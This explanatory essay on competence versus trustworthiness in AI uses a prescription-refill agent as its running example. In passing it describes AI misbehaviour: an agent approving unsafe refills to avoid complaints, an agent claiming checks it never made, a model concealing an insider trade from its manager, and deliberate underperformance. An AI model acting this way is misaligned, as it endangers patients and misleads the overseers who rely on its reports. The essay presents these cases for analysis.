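# Competence and trustworthiness in AI systems: what it takes to be reliably competent at a given task

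## What is the difference between competence and trustworthiness?

Competence is the ability to do a task dependably and to the standard the task requires. Trustworthiness includes competence but also requires good reason to expect that the ability will be used for the task and that its limits will be apparent. People have long drawn this distinction when choosing doctors, employees and business partners. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because hospitals and armed forces are giving AI systems work in which a mistake can kill. Psychologists, security engineers and standards bodies all use both terms, but not always with the same meanings.

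### An agent that renews prescriptions

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to handle the several hundred prescription refill requests it gets each week. An agent is built on a model, a program that gained its abilities through training on large amounts of data. Engineers give the model tools, here access to patient records and a link to the pharmacy, and run it in a loop where it takes a step, receives the result and takes the next step. The agent can approve each request, refuse it or refer it to a doctor.

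Most requests are easy. A man asks for his usual blood-pressure tablets and his readings are steady, so the agent should approve the request. Another patient asks for a drug that a specialist stopped last month, so the agent should refuse. A woman asks for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can harm the liver and bone marrow. Patients who take it need regular blood tests, and her last one was seven months ago. A doctor should review her case before she gets more tablets, so the agent should refer the request.

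Before connecting the agent, the clinic's manager would want to know whether it has the capability to do the task, meaning that it can do it under favourable conditions. Developers often test capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Here the benchmark might be 500 old requests and the decisions experienced pharmacists made on them. The score measures performance, which is what the system did on those tasks. Performance may fall short of capability, for instance when a hospital letter was scanned crookedly and is hard to read.

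The manager would also want to know whether the agent succeeds consistently. It might refer the methotrexate request on Monday and approve an identical one on Thursday, because a model's output usually depends partly on chance. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and ordinary variation in conditions. Competence is capability and reliability together, to the standard and under the conditions that the task sets.

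A competent agent may still use its ability to pursue a different goal. If the vendor had trained this one to close requests without complaints, the agent might find the overdue blood test and approve the methotrexate anyway, because patients complain about refusals and delays but hardly ever about approvals. AI researchers treat this as a failure of alignment, the match between what a system aims at, or acts as if it aims at, and what the people it serves want.

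Finally, a trustworthy agent shows when it can't judge a request reliably. If it has no good basis for judging a combination of drugs, it refers the request instead of approving it as smoothly as it would approve blood-pressure tablets. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares AI systems with human staff from the standpoint of personnel security, counts acknowledging limitations among the marks of a trustworthy AI. It also reports that most commercial language models at the time presented their answers with equal confidence even when uncertain.

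### Four combinations, and why the remedies differ

Trustworthiness includes competence, so an agent that cannot do a task is not trustworthy for that task, however good its intentions. A trustworthy agent must also apply the ability it has to the task, and its limits must be visible. An agent can meet these two further requirements whether or not it is competent. We can call an agent that meets them "loyal", though for machines the word describes behaviour and implies no feelings. An agent can therefore be both competent and loyal, only competent, only loyal, or neither.

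| | A person | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and loyal | A pharmacist who clears routine renewals and telephones the doctor about the odd ones | An agent that decides routine renewals correctly and refers the methotrexate request, with the date of the last blood test |
| Competent but not loyal | A pharmacist who knows the rules well and moves patients to a brand that pays her a commission | An agent that finds the overdue test and approves anyway, because approvals bring fewer complaints |
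| Loyal but not competent | A trainee who wants to help and asks about whatever she does not know | An agent with a poor grasp of drug interactions that refers most requests |
| Neither | A clerk who cannot read the test results and signs the whole pile to get home | An agent that misreads doses and reports checking records that it never opened |

The trainee who asks does little harm, though she also gets little done. A helper who does not know what she does not know is worse. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes a mentor who means well by a younger colleague but does not know who in the organisation should hear about what, and who could seriously harm that colleague's career. Goodwill does not prevent this, because being open about one's limits also takes some skill in knowing where they are.

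When a person or AI system is willing but unskilled, the remedy is to improve their skill or narrow the task. The clinic can give its agent fuller records and better training, or restrict it to blood-pressure tablets. None of this fixes disloyalty, and more skill may make the problem worse, since the pharmacist who takes commissions would choose her patients more cleverly. It would help to remove the commission, limit what she can do alone, have someone without a stake check her decisions, or replace her. For the agent, the equivalent of the commission is whatever its training rewarded, and the vendor would have to change that.

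The clinic may not be able to tell from an error count whether an agent is unskilled or disloyal. Take two agents that each get 20 requests wrong out of 1,000. One makes scattered mistakes, some approvals and some refusals, mostly where the records are messy. The other's 20 mistakes are all approvals of an expensive drug made by the vendor's parent company. Both agents score 98%, but only the first one's errors call for better records. An unskilled agent will also tend to make the same sort of mistakes in a test as at work, so the clinic can detect the problem with a fair test. A skilled but disloyal agent is able to pass that test.

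Martin and Mercer raise a related worry that people may over-trust a model that is nearly always right, and so miss the one very damaging lie. In one of their examples, a language model received an inside tip about a lucrative stock trade, acted on it despite having information that the company disapproved of insider trading, and concealed the reason when reporting to its manager. They add that such cases can be explained without supposing that the model intended to deceive as a person would. That is a fair caution about motives, but the employer's problem is much the same either way, because the model was able to trade but gave a false account of its trading.

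How sharply failures of competence can be separated from failures of trustworthiness depends on how the task is defined. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) imagines a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but takes no account of nearby civilians. A second system strikes less reliably because its safeguards sometimes hold it back. Wood concludes that it is a mistake to rank the two systems on a single scale of trustworthiness. One could reply that the first system is incompetent at the task set by the laws of war, which is to strike only where the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. This reply works if the task includes that condition and the system lacks the means to apply it. If the system can estimate civilian deaths but disregards the estimate, calling it incompetent would lead engineers to improve its estimates when the fault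 lies in how it uses them.

### Trust is an attitude, trustworthiness a property

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, distinguish trust, an attitude that a person holds towards a system, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that justifies the attitude. Everyday speech and some research use the two terms interchangeably. Reliance differs from both. A doctor relies on the clinic's agent when she acts on the expectation that its approvals are sound, for example by letting them go out unread, and she may do that only because the queue is long. On most philosophical accounts, trust is reliance plus some further expectation, such as goodwill, and philosophers disagree over whether a machine could meet it.

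People can trust a system that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. Peters and Visser list influences on trust that are unrelated to how good the system is, including the user's personality and culture. They point out that no system wins everyone's trust, and that people often trust systems that do not deserve it. Relying on a system when it is wrong is called overtrust, and ignoring it when it is right is called disuse. At the clinic, overtrust would result in the methotrexate being mailed out, while disuse would result in a doctor re-reading three hundred blood-pressure renewals.

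Increasing trust is therefore a poor goal for a designer. Many researchers have hoped that users would trust AI systems more if the systems explained their outputs, but the experiments that Peters and Visser review found that explanations sometimes increased trust, sometimes reduced it and sometimes had no effect. One possible reason is that an explanation can expose a fault that the user would otherwise have missed, which rightly lowers trust.

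### How the distinction developed

Competence has not always counted as a part of trustworthiness. In the Yale studies of persuasion that Hovland, Janis and Kelley published in 1953, a speaker's credibility depended on two separate things, expertise and trustworthiness, and the second meant having no motive to lie. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman brought ability inside the concept. They reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of what leads one person to trust another and reduced the factors to three. Ability is the group of skills that gives a person influence within some specific domain, so that a company may trust an analyst with its figures and keep the same analyst away from an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. (They note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric*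 has a similar trio.)

Mayer and colleagues held that the three factors can vary independently and that each is a matter of degree, so trustworthiness is a continuum. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They also denied that predictability is enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they avoid bringing any.

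This model has two limits when applied to machines. It covers ability, benevolence and integrity as the trusting person perceives them, so it explains why people trust but not whether their trust is justified. Mayer and colleagues also limited their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, so applying it to software extends the theory.

In their work on human-robot trust, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman distinguish trust in an agent's performance from trust in its morality. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes a study in which participants judged whether each of 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", was closer to trusting that an agent can complete a task or to trusting that it will not put one at risk. Malle and Ullman expected two clusters but found four: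 capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Ullman later asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into groups without labels. Three quarters of them made four or more groups, and benevolence emerged as a fifth dimension. The terms for competence and reliability lay along a performance axis, and those for ethics, transparency and benevolence lay along a moral one. Under their 2021 definition of trust, given in the HRI Scale Database's entry *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), the truster likewise expects some mix of performance and morality.

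The evidence is stronger for two halves than for five parts. When people rate a particular robot or person, their scores on the separate scales tend to be correlated, often above 0.5, and the usual statistical analysis finds only two factors. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance scales may be enough for rating a self-driving car, but that rating a robot that talks may also require the moral scales. The clinic's agent is like the robot that talks, because it writes to patients and reports on its own work, and those reports can be honest or dishonest.

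Security engineers define "trusted" and "trustworthy" without reference to anyone's attitude. They call a component trusted if its failure can break the system's security policy, and trustworthy if it will not fail. An organisation can therefore come to trust a system simply by connecting it. When the clinic lets its agent send approvals straight to the pharmacy, the agent becomes a trusted component even if every doctor there dislikes it. That decision does not make the agent trustworthy.

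### Official definitions

Standards bodies define trustworthiness more broadly. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a published vocabulary, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information-technology committee of the two international standards organisations, drew this common definition from its members' contributions. The vocabulary lists reliability as one of fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness, alongside others such as privacy, security and usability. A system is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

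The word "verifiable" makes this definition demanding. If the clinic's agent decided every request correctly but nobody could demonstrate it with objective evidence, the agent would not qualify. The vocabulary can also mislead readers who come from psychology. In ISO/IEC, "integrity" means that no one has altered data without authority, or that a system is accurate and complete. It does not refer to honest principles, and the list does not include benevolence.

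The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The system is valid and reliable, safe, fair, careful with private information, able to resist attacks and recover from them, open enough that someone can answer for its results, and explainable to the people who use it. Validity and reliability are the necessary base for trustworthiness, but they are not sufficient. An agent that made every renewal decision correctly but leaked the patients' records would not be trustworthy. NIST is now revising the framework that includes this list, according to the online version of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

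In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret the European Union's AI Act as treating a system as trustworthy in a given context of use to the extent that it functions correctly there, meaning that it continues to meet explicit requirements set in advance. These requirements include accuracy, human oversight and transparency, which an inspector can check far more easily than anything like benevolence. They give less guidance on requests that nobody foresaw when writing them. For such requests, the clinic depends on how the agent uses its ability and whether it refers the case.

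## When is it true that an AI system can do a task?

An AI system has to be able to do its task before anyone can sensibly rely on it, but it isn't obvious what counts as being able. A vendor might say that its agent can handle refill requests because it handled one correctly in a demonstration. A doctor might deny this because the agent got one wrong last week. Neither event settles whether the agent can do the task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) work out what would settle it. Their main example is the large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

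### One success is not enough

Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone must choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Vases from another dynasty would reveal little about his ability unless they closely resembled Ming ones. The simplest test is to show Kevin one vase, in one room, and conclude that he has the ability if and only if he answers correctly.

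But Kevin might be lucky, since a guesser with two possible answers is right half the time. UNIFORM, an imaginary model, ignores its input and picks every token at random from its whole vocabulary. It therefore has some chance of producing any text a real language model produces, including a correct sum or a sound diagnosis, yet hardly anyone would say it can add or diagnose. In a thin sense, people are able to do whatever they in fact do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die, but ability in that sense is no use to a clinic. Harding and Sharadin therefore make reliability their first requirement: the more reliably a model succeeds over a range of suitable questions, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability.

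A model from educational testing shows how fast the evidence builds up. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability and describes this model as one candidate. People who have the skills that a question requires answer correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. People who lack them answer correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose that for Kevin's vases *s* is 10% and *g* is 50%. One right answer multiplies the odds that he has the ability by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which is weak evidence. Ten right answers in a row multiply the odds by about 357, if his slips and guesses are independent. A wrong answer divides the odds by five, so it is stronger evidence than a right one, but it is not proof. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the same point about single failures.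 A model may fail one item because the wording was ambiguous or because the scoring program misread its answer, so evaluators should look for a pattern across groups of similar items. At the clinic, one such group would be requests for drugs that require blood tests.

How often a system must succeed to count as able to do a task depends on the task. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, notes that a baseball player who gets a safe hit about 30% of the time may count as a competent hitter, while someone who falls off a bicycle on more than half of their attempts cannot ride one. Harding and Sharadin point out that even one success may be cause for concern when the ability is harmful, such as producing hate speech.

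### Failure despite the ability

Kevin may also get vases wrong because the light is poor or he is distracted, even though he still has the ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Cognitive scientists who follow him use "competence" for the underlying ability alone, whether or not it leads to reliable performance.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies probably drop their favourite toys because of poor motor control, not ignorance of gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. But when a failure remains after researchers have removed the obvious obstacle, a missing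 ability becomes the better explanation. Researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language so that his vocal tract would not hold him back, and he learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

Language models show similar gaps. They often do better when the prompt includes worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, or when engineers change how the program selects tokens. None of these changes alters the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Harding and Sharadin's second requirement is therefore that a definition of ability must allow a model's ability to stay the same while its performance varies with how people prompt or run it. A natural proposal, which they call the orthodox analysis, is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings and so on). They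 suggest that most machine-learning practitioners work with this analysis.

### Success without the ability

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the labels of all the test vases. Or he might be sorting them by condition, in a batch where the shabby ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case, his chance of answering correctly without the ability would be close to 100%, instead of the 50% used in the calculation above, and ten right answers would be almost no evidence that he has it.

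In their example for language models, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has repeated the number it was given instead of adding. In another version, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57. A prompt that gave away the answer to every question would make almost any model reliable, so under the orthodox analysis the model would count as having abilities it lacks.

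This problem occurs in real evaluations. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that an early language model, BERT, owed much of its high score on a test of logical inference to three shortcuts. One was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts led to the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the public dataset of causes and effects they were using to study causal reasoning. But a shortcut is a problem only if it could give wrong answers. If the shabby vases were always the forgeries, we could fairly say that Kevin can detect forgeries by looking at a vase's condition.

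### What it means for a model to "try"

On an old philosophical analysis, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. They say a model is "trying" to do a task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, without claiming that models have a will. On their definition, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the task's questions, it succeeds if it tries.

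One proposed behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task has two parts. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't matter. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should alter its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part, because it still answers 57 when the question becomes 24 + 34. A model that picks random numbers fails the second, because writing "plus" for "+" will probably produce a different number. A model can pass the test without answering correctly. If it gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, it may well be trying to add and getting it wrong.

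To assess an ability, the evaluator gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test of whether the model was trying, and counts successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. This tests capability rather than competence, because the evaluator can look for the best conditions, while a clinic using the model can't do that for each request.

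An evaluator who discards outputs where the model seems not to have tried may be left with only a handful, and Harding and Sharadin accept that successes among these would be weak evidence. Ordinary unreliability can also look like a failure to try. For example, a model may add correctly when the question uses "+" but make mistakes when it uses "plus". Because its answer changed when it should have stayed the same, the evaluator may discard a failed attempt and overestimate the model's success rate. It helps to run each wording several times and to report how many outputs were discarded and why. When a task has few possible answers, the evaluator also has to choose changes that should alter the answer. Swapping one forgery for another matters to the task, but the right answer is still "forgery".

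Evaluators may be unable to test translation by making irrelevant changes to the text, because almost any change matters. They also cannot use behaviour alone to distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin conclude that evaluators will sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

The idea that a model can do a task if it would succeed when it tried also faces a logical objection. Developers often train models on human ratings to stop them producing hate speech, which mostly makes a model less likely to try and leaves the ability in place. If such training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, it would be natural to say that the ability had gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can borrow a fix from the literature on human ability, which also requires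 that the agent have a practically available action that would accomplish the task. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. Theories that treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying inherit some of the same problems, as Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*.

The objection matters less for everyday tasks, where a model clearly tries some of the time. The analysis is useful there because it separates two ways to improve a score. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it does. The analysis also allows for a model that has an ability but deliberately underperforms.

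### Crediting too much and too little

A system can perform a task well without having the ability being tested, or perform it badly despite having that ability, so evaluators can make two opposite mistakes. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise what they call the ascription fallacy, the inference from human-level results to human-like mechanisms. They focus on Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts such choices well, and its developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the training rewarded agreement with people, so agreement would be expected whatever the mechanism. They also gave other language models a description of one standard decision task, without training them on it, and these models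 fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur. This is a good objection to claims about how Centaur works, but it does not show that Centaur cannot predict human choices.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the opposite mistake of assuming that a failure always reveals a missing ability. Language models had matched average human performance on puzzles that involve working out how a string of letters such as ABC has changed and applying the same change to another string. They did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing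 a success because the machine's method isn't human. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add even if no person adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because it has no entry for a new sum.

Unequal tests can make an AI system seem less competent than it is. In one comparison, people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which can lead researchers to demand near-perfect accuracy from a machine while excusing human slips. Scientists therefore have reason to discount some failures, but a clinic can't, because a wrong approval harms the patient just as much if an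 awkward prompt caused it.

Evidence from inside a model can help with both mistakes. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of evidence: how a model behaves, what information researchers can decode from its internal states, and what happens when they alter those states. Researchers decoded the position of the pieces from the internal states of a small network that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they altered those states to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was evidently using a representation of the board and not just a list of familiar openings. Van Duijn and colleagues find almost no evidence of the second and third kinds about agents for the mental abilities they survey, so evaluators of agents must rely mostly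 on behaviour.

### What the ability belongs to

If a model can solve a puzzle only when it can run code, it is unclear whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model and the code together. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat the prompt, the sampling settings and any output filter as background conditions. They regard this as a convention, and their rule for choosing a convention is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. By the same reasoning, elaborate surrounding software can amount to a new model.

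van Duijn and colleagues draw the line further out for agents. They count the harness, the code around the language model, as part of the agent. Agents that had failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably once the harness added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The boundary may have to go wider still. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, observe that tests of individual drones show little about what a swarm can do. For the clinic, the choice of boundary changes the verdict.

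| What "it" refers to | Can it renew prescriptions? |
|---|---|
| The bare model | No. It has no access to records or the pharmacy, though it may reach the right decision if someone puts the full record in its prompt |
| The model with record search and a pharmacy link | Yes, if it reliably finds what it needs and decides correctly |
| The same agent with a filter that blocks every methotrexate approval | Not for methotrexate, even when the patient's blood tests are up to date |
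| The same agent with a strict limit on how much it can write before deciding | Perhaps only for simple requests |

In the third row, the model keeps an ability that the whole system lacks. Philosophers distinguish between general and specific ability in such cases. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racket, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve there and then. The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides competence into three parts, which Carter illustrates with driving. The innermost part, the "seat", is in the driver's brain and body, and remains even when the driver is asleep or drunk. The "shape" is being awake, sober and alert. The "situation" includes a decent road and enough light. A complete competence needs all three. The scheme fits the clinic's agent fairly well, with the parameters as the seat, the prompt and settings as the shape,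 and legible records and a working pharmacy link as the situation.

A vendor's evidence often concerns only a system's underlying skill. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is having the ability to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued instead in 2001 that it is knowledge of a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to do the thing. One case in their favour is a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski but still knows how and can teach others. Ryle's defenders can reply that she keeps the ability in a sense, since she would succeed in suitable circumstances. Whichever view is right, a buyer should not treat a system's good explanation of a task as proof that it will do the task well. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. An agent may likewise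 state the rule on blood tests correctly and still approve a methotrexate prescription that breaks it.

### When "it can renew prescriptions" is true or false

Before the clinic's manager can test the vendor's claim, she has to know which system it is about. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) builds on Harding and Sharadin's analysis and separates a system's identity, such as its name, version and any further training, from its operational context, including its settings, tools and limit on computation. If the vendor demonstrated the agent with a high limit on computation and then supplied it with a low one, the clinic would have bought a different system from the one demonstrated.

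She then has to define the task. "Renewing prescriptions" might mean deciding routine blood-pressure requests or deciding everything that arrives, including crookedly scanned letters. She also has to define the right decision, because an agent that refers every request to a doctor never approves a dangerous one but saves the doctors no work. Different kinds of error need different standards of reliability, since an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a wrong approval of methotrexate could destroy a patient's liver.

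To check that the agent is doing the task and not something that resembles it, the manager can reuse the test for trying. She changes the date of the last blood test in the methotrexate request from seven months ago to last week, with normal results. The agent should now approve the request instead of referring it. Then she restores the date and changes the patient's name or the wording of the request, and the agent should refer it again. An agent that refers every methotrexate request would fail the first check, and one that responds to how politely patients write would fail the second.

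If a clinic's AI agent fails at a task, the clinic will want to know which step went wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures success on a task when the model is given nothing, when it is given the correct results of earlier steps, and when it is given deliberately falsified results. Suppose the agent decides 85% of methotrexate requests correctly when it has to find the blood test itself, and 99% when a nurse supplies the test's date. Then its judgement is mostly sound, but its record search needs work. If it also approves a request based on a false date that someone typed in, even though the record shows the true one, the clinic should make it check supplied dates against the record.

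Memorised answers may be enough in a narrow job. Harding and Sharadin allow that Kevin could earn his living at an auction house where he meets only vases that he has seen before. He would have the ability in that setting but not in general. Patients at the clinic, however, arrive with combinations of drugs that were in no test, and how far test results apply to such cases is a separate problem. The manager could check a claim such as "this version of the agent, with this prompt and full access to the records, correctly decides at least 99% of adult patients' requests for the forty drugs on a list, and wrongly approves no more than one in ten thousand." She will have to check it again if the clinic replaces its record system.

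## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

Suppose the clinic's manager checks the vendor's claim about the refill agent and finds it to be true. Many philosophers would say that the agent is reliable, but that no further test could show it to be trustworthy, because a machine is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. Others think machines can be trustworthy, though not in the way friends are. Both sides start from an account of trust between people.

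### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, and their main evidence is how people react when things go wrong. In a 1986 paper that shaped the modern debate, Annette Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who reportedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had overslept, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them the way a friend betrays someone by passing on their secret.

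For Baier, the extra factor is goodwill. She held that we trust people when we rely on them to take care of something out of goodwill towards us, and not from fear or by accident (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster also relies on his victims' goodwill but does not trust them. Goodwill may not be necessary either. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that professionals often trust one another because of their competence, with little regard to anyone's feelings.

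Russell Hardin based trust on the trusted person's interests rather than their goodwill. On his account, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reason to look after my interests. This fits a customer's trust in a pharmacist who wants repeat business, but it fits a small child's trust in a parent less well, since the child makes no such assessment.

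Karen Jones argued in 2012 that trustworthy people are competent and treat the fact that someone is counting on them for something as a strong reason to do it. The fullest form of her account also requires them to signal what others can count on them for. Onora O'Neill looks for honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill's account suits professional life, because a patient can judge whether a doctor is honest and capable without knowing whether the doctor likes him.

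### Declining as a part of trustworthiness

Katherine Hawley thought that commitment, rather than motive, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. She imagined a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work, so you eat the leftovers. You rely on her, but if she brings less one day, you have no grounds for complaint. Now suppose you have discussed tomorrow's lunch and she has let you count on it. If she then brings nothing, you can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, because she made a commitment. It doesn't matter whether she made it out of kindness or habit.

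In her 2019 book *How to Be Trustworthy*, Hawley concluded that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. People can fail at this by neglecting their commitments or by making ones they cannot fulfil. A neighbour who offers to rewire your kitchen without knowing how is untrustworthy in the second way, even if his offer is sincere. He would have been more trustworthy if he had declined, even though he would still not know how to do the work.

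On Hawley's account, trustworthiness therefore requires competence. A trustworthy person needs enough skill for whatever she takes on, and enough judgement to know the limits of that skill. By this standard, an agent in a clinic that decides only blood-pressure renewals and refers the rest may be more trustworthy than a cleverer one that decides everything. A benchmark that gives no credit for referrals would rank the cleverer agent higher.

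But Hawley's account also implies that one can be trustworthy by committing to almost nothing. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe a self-driving car that will not take on any job, including driving you to City Hall. Hardly anyone would call it trustworthy. Hawley's partial answer for people is that we take on further commitments by entering a role, as a doctor does by opening a practice. It is harder to say how a car enters a role, unless the commitment belongs to the company that sold it.

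### The charge of a category mistake

If trust requires goodwill, or a response to being counted on, it is natural to doubt that machines qualify. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the sceptics' reasoning as an argument with two premises, roughly as follows:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations towards those who trust it.
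2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. That same year he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Sceptics of this kind think it is as much a mistake to call an AI system untrustworthy as to call it trustworthy.

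Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by examining three kinds of theory of trust, which *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) reviews. The first bases trust on goodwill, which a machine doesn't have. The second bases it on what the trusted party ought to do, so that party must be a fit target for blame, and a machine is not. The third treats trust as a rational estimate of how likely someone is to perform. Machines can meet that standard, as can other objects such as bridges, and Ryan concludes that the theory describes only reliance and that we should speak of "reliable AI" instead.

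Some sceptics add that talk of trustworthy AI does harm. Joanna Bryson warned in 2018 that companies could use it to blame their software for their own failures. This is a reason to use the word "trustworthy" carefully, but it does not show that the word cannot apply to AI. Dropping the word would also deprive patients of a natural way to voice suspicion about a system they cannot inspect, because if trust cannot properly apply to AI systems, neither can distrust.

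The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise may be less secure than it looks, because Jones wrote in 1996 that only agents can be trusted, "natural or artificial". By agents she meant things with wills, in a broad sense that included firms. Georg Starke and colleagues try to show that present systems have a minimal kind of agency. They compare them with a Berlin key, which helps to get doors locked because its owner cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is the right kind of agency, since it leaves open whether such a system can answer for anything. Their doubt seems correct, because if a key has enough agency to be trusted, the sceptic can no longer contrast people with tools.

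The first premise is more open to challenge. Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. In both, someone in a risky position depends on a party that is reliable and has some further quality. That quality may be a sense of moral obligation in a person, while in an AI system it is a set of ethical features such as fairness, openness to scrutiny and respect for human autonomy. One of their examples is skin cancer detection software, some of which performs markedly worse on dark skin.

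Part of this extra element may just be reliability. A detector that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable at examining all the clinic's patients, even if it scored well on a test set of mostly light-skinned patients. But leaving the final choice of treatment to the patient is separate from accuracy, so the proposal does add something there.

### Obligations without motives

Simion and Kelp also reject the first premise. They quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we are often content to trust people while knowing little of their psychology, as long as they have the traits needed to get the job done. In Simion and Kelp's view, to be trustworthy is to have a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function.

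They distinguish two sources of function. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker intended it to cut. It also has an "etiological" function, which comes from history. Earlier knives benefited people by cutting things, and that is part of why knives still exist. A heart has only an etiological function. It ought to pump blood because the pumping of earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning.

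This distinction solves a problem about bad design. A cancer detector might be designed so badly that it can't recognise the most common tumours. It would still do everything its design requires, so if its obligations came from its design alone, it would be as trustworthy as a normal detector. Simion and Kelp reply that cancer detectors continue to exist because they find tumours, and that this history takes priority over design when the two conflict. The defective detector therefore fails to meet an obligation that the normal one meets.

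Their account also gives a reason to include features on official lists of what makes a system trustworthy, or to leave them out. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions, because a rejected applicant needs to know what to change. A diagnostic system may not need to explain as much to patients, because in complicated cases most of them would learn little from an explanation.

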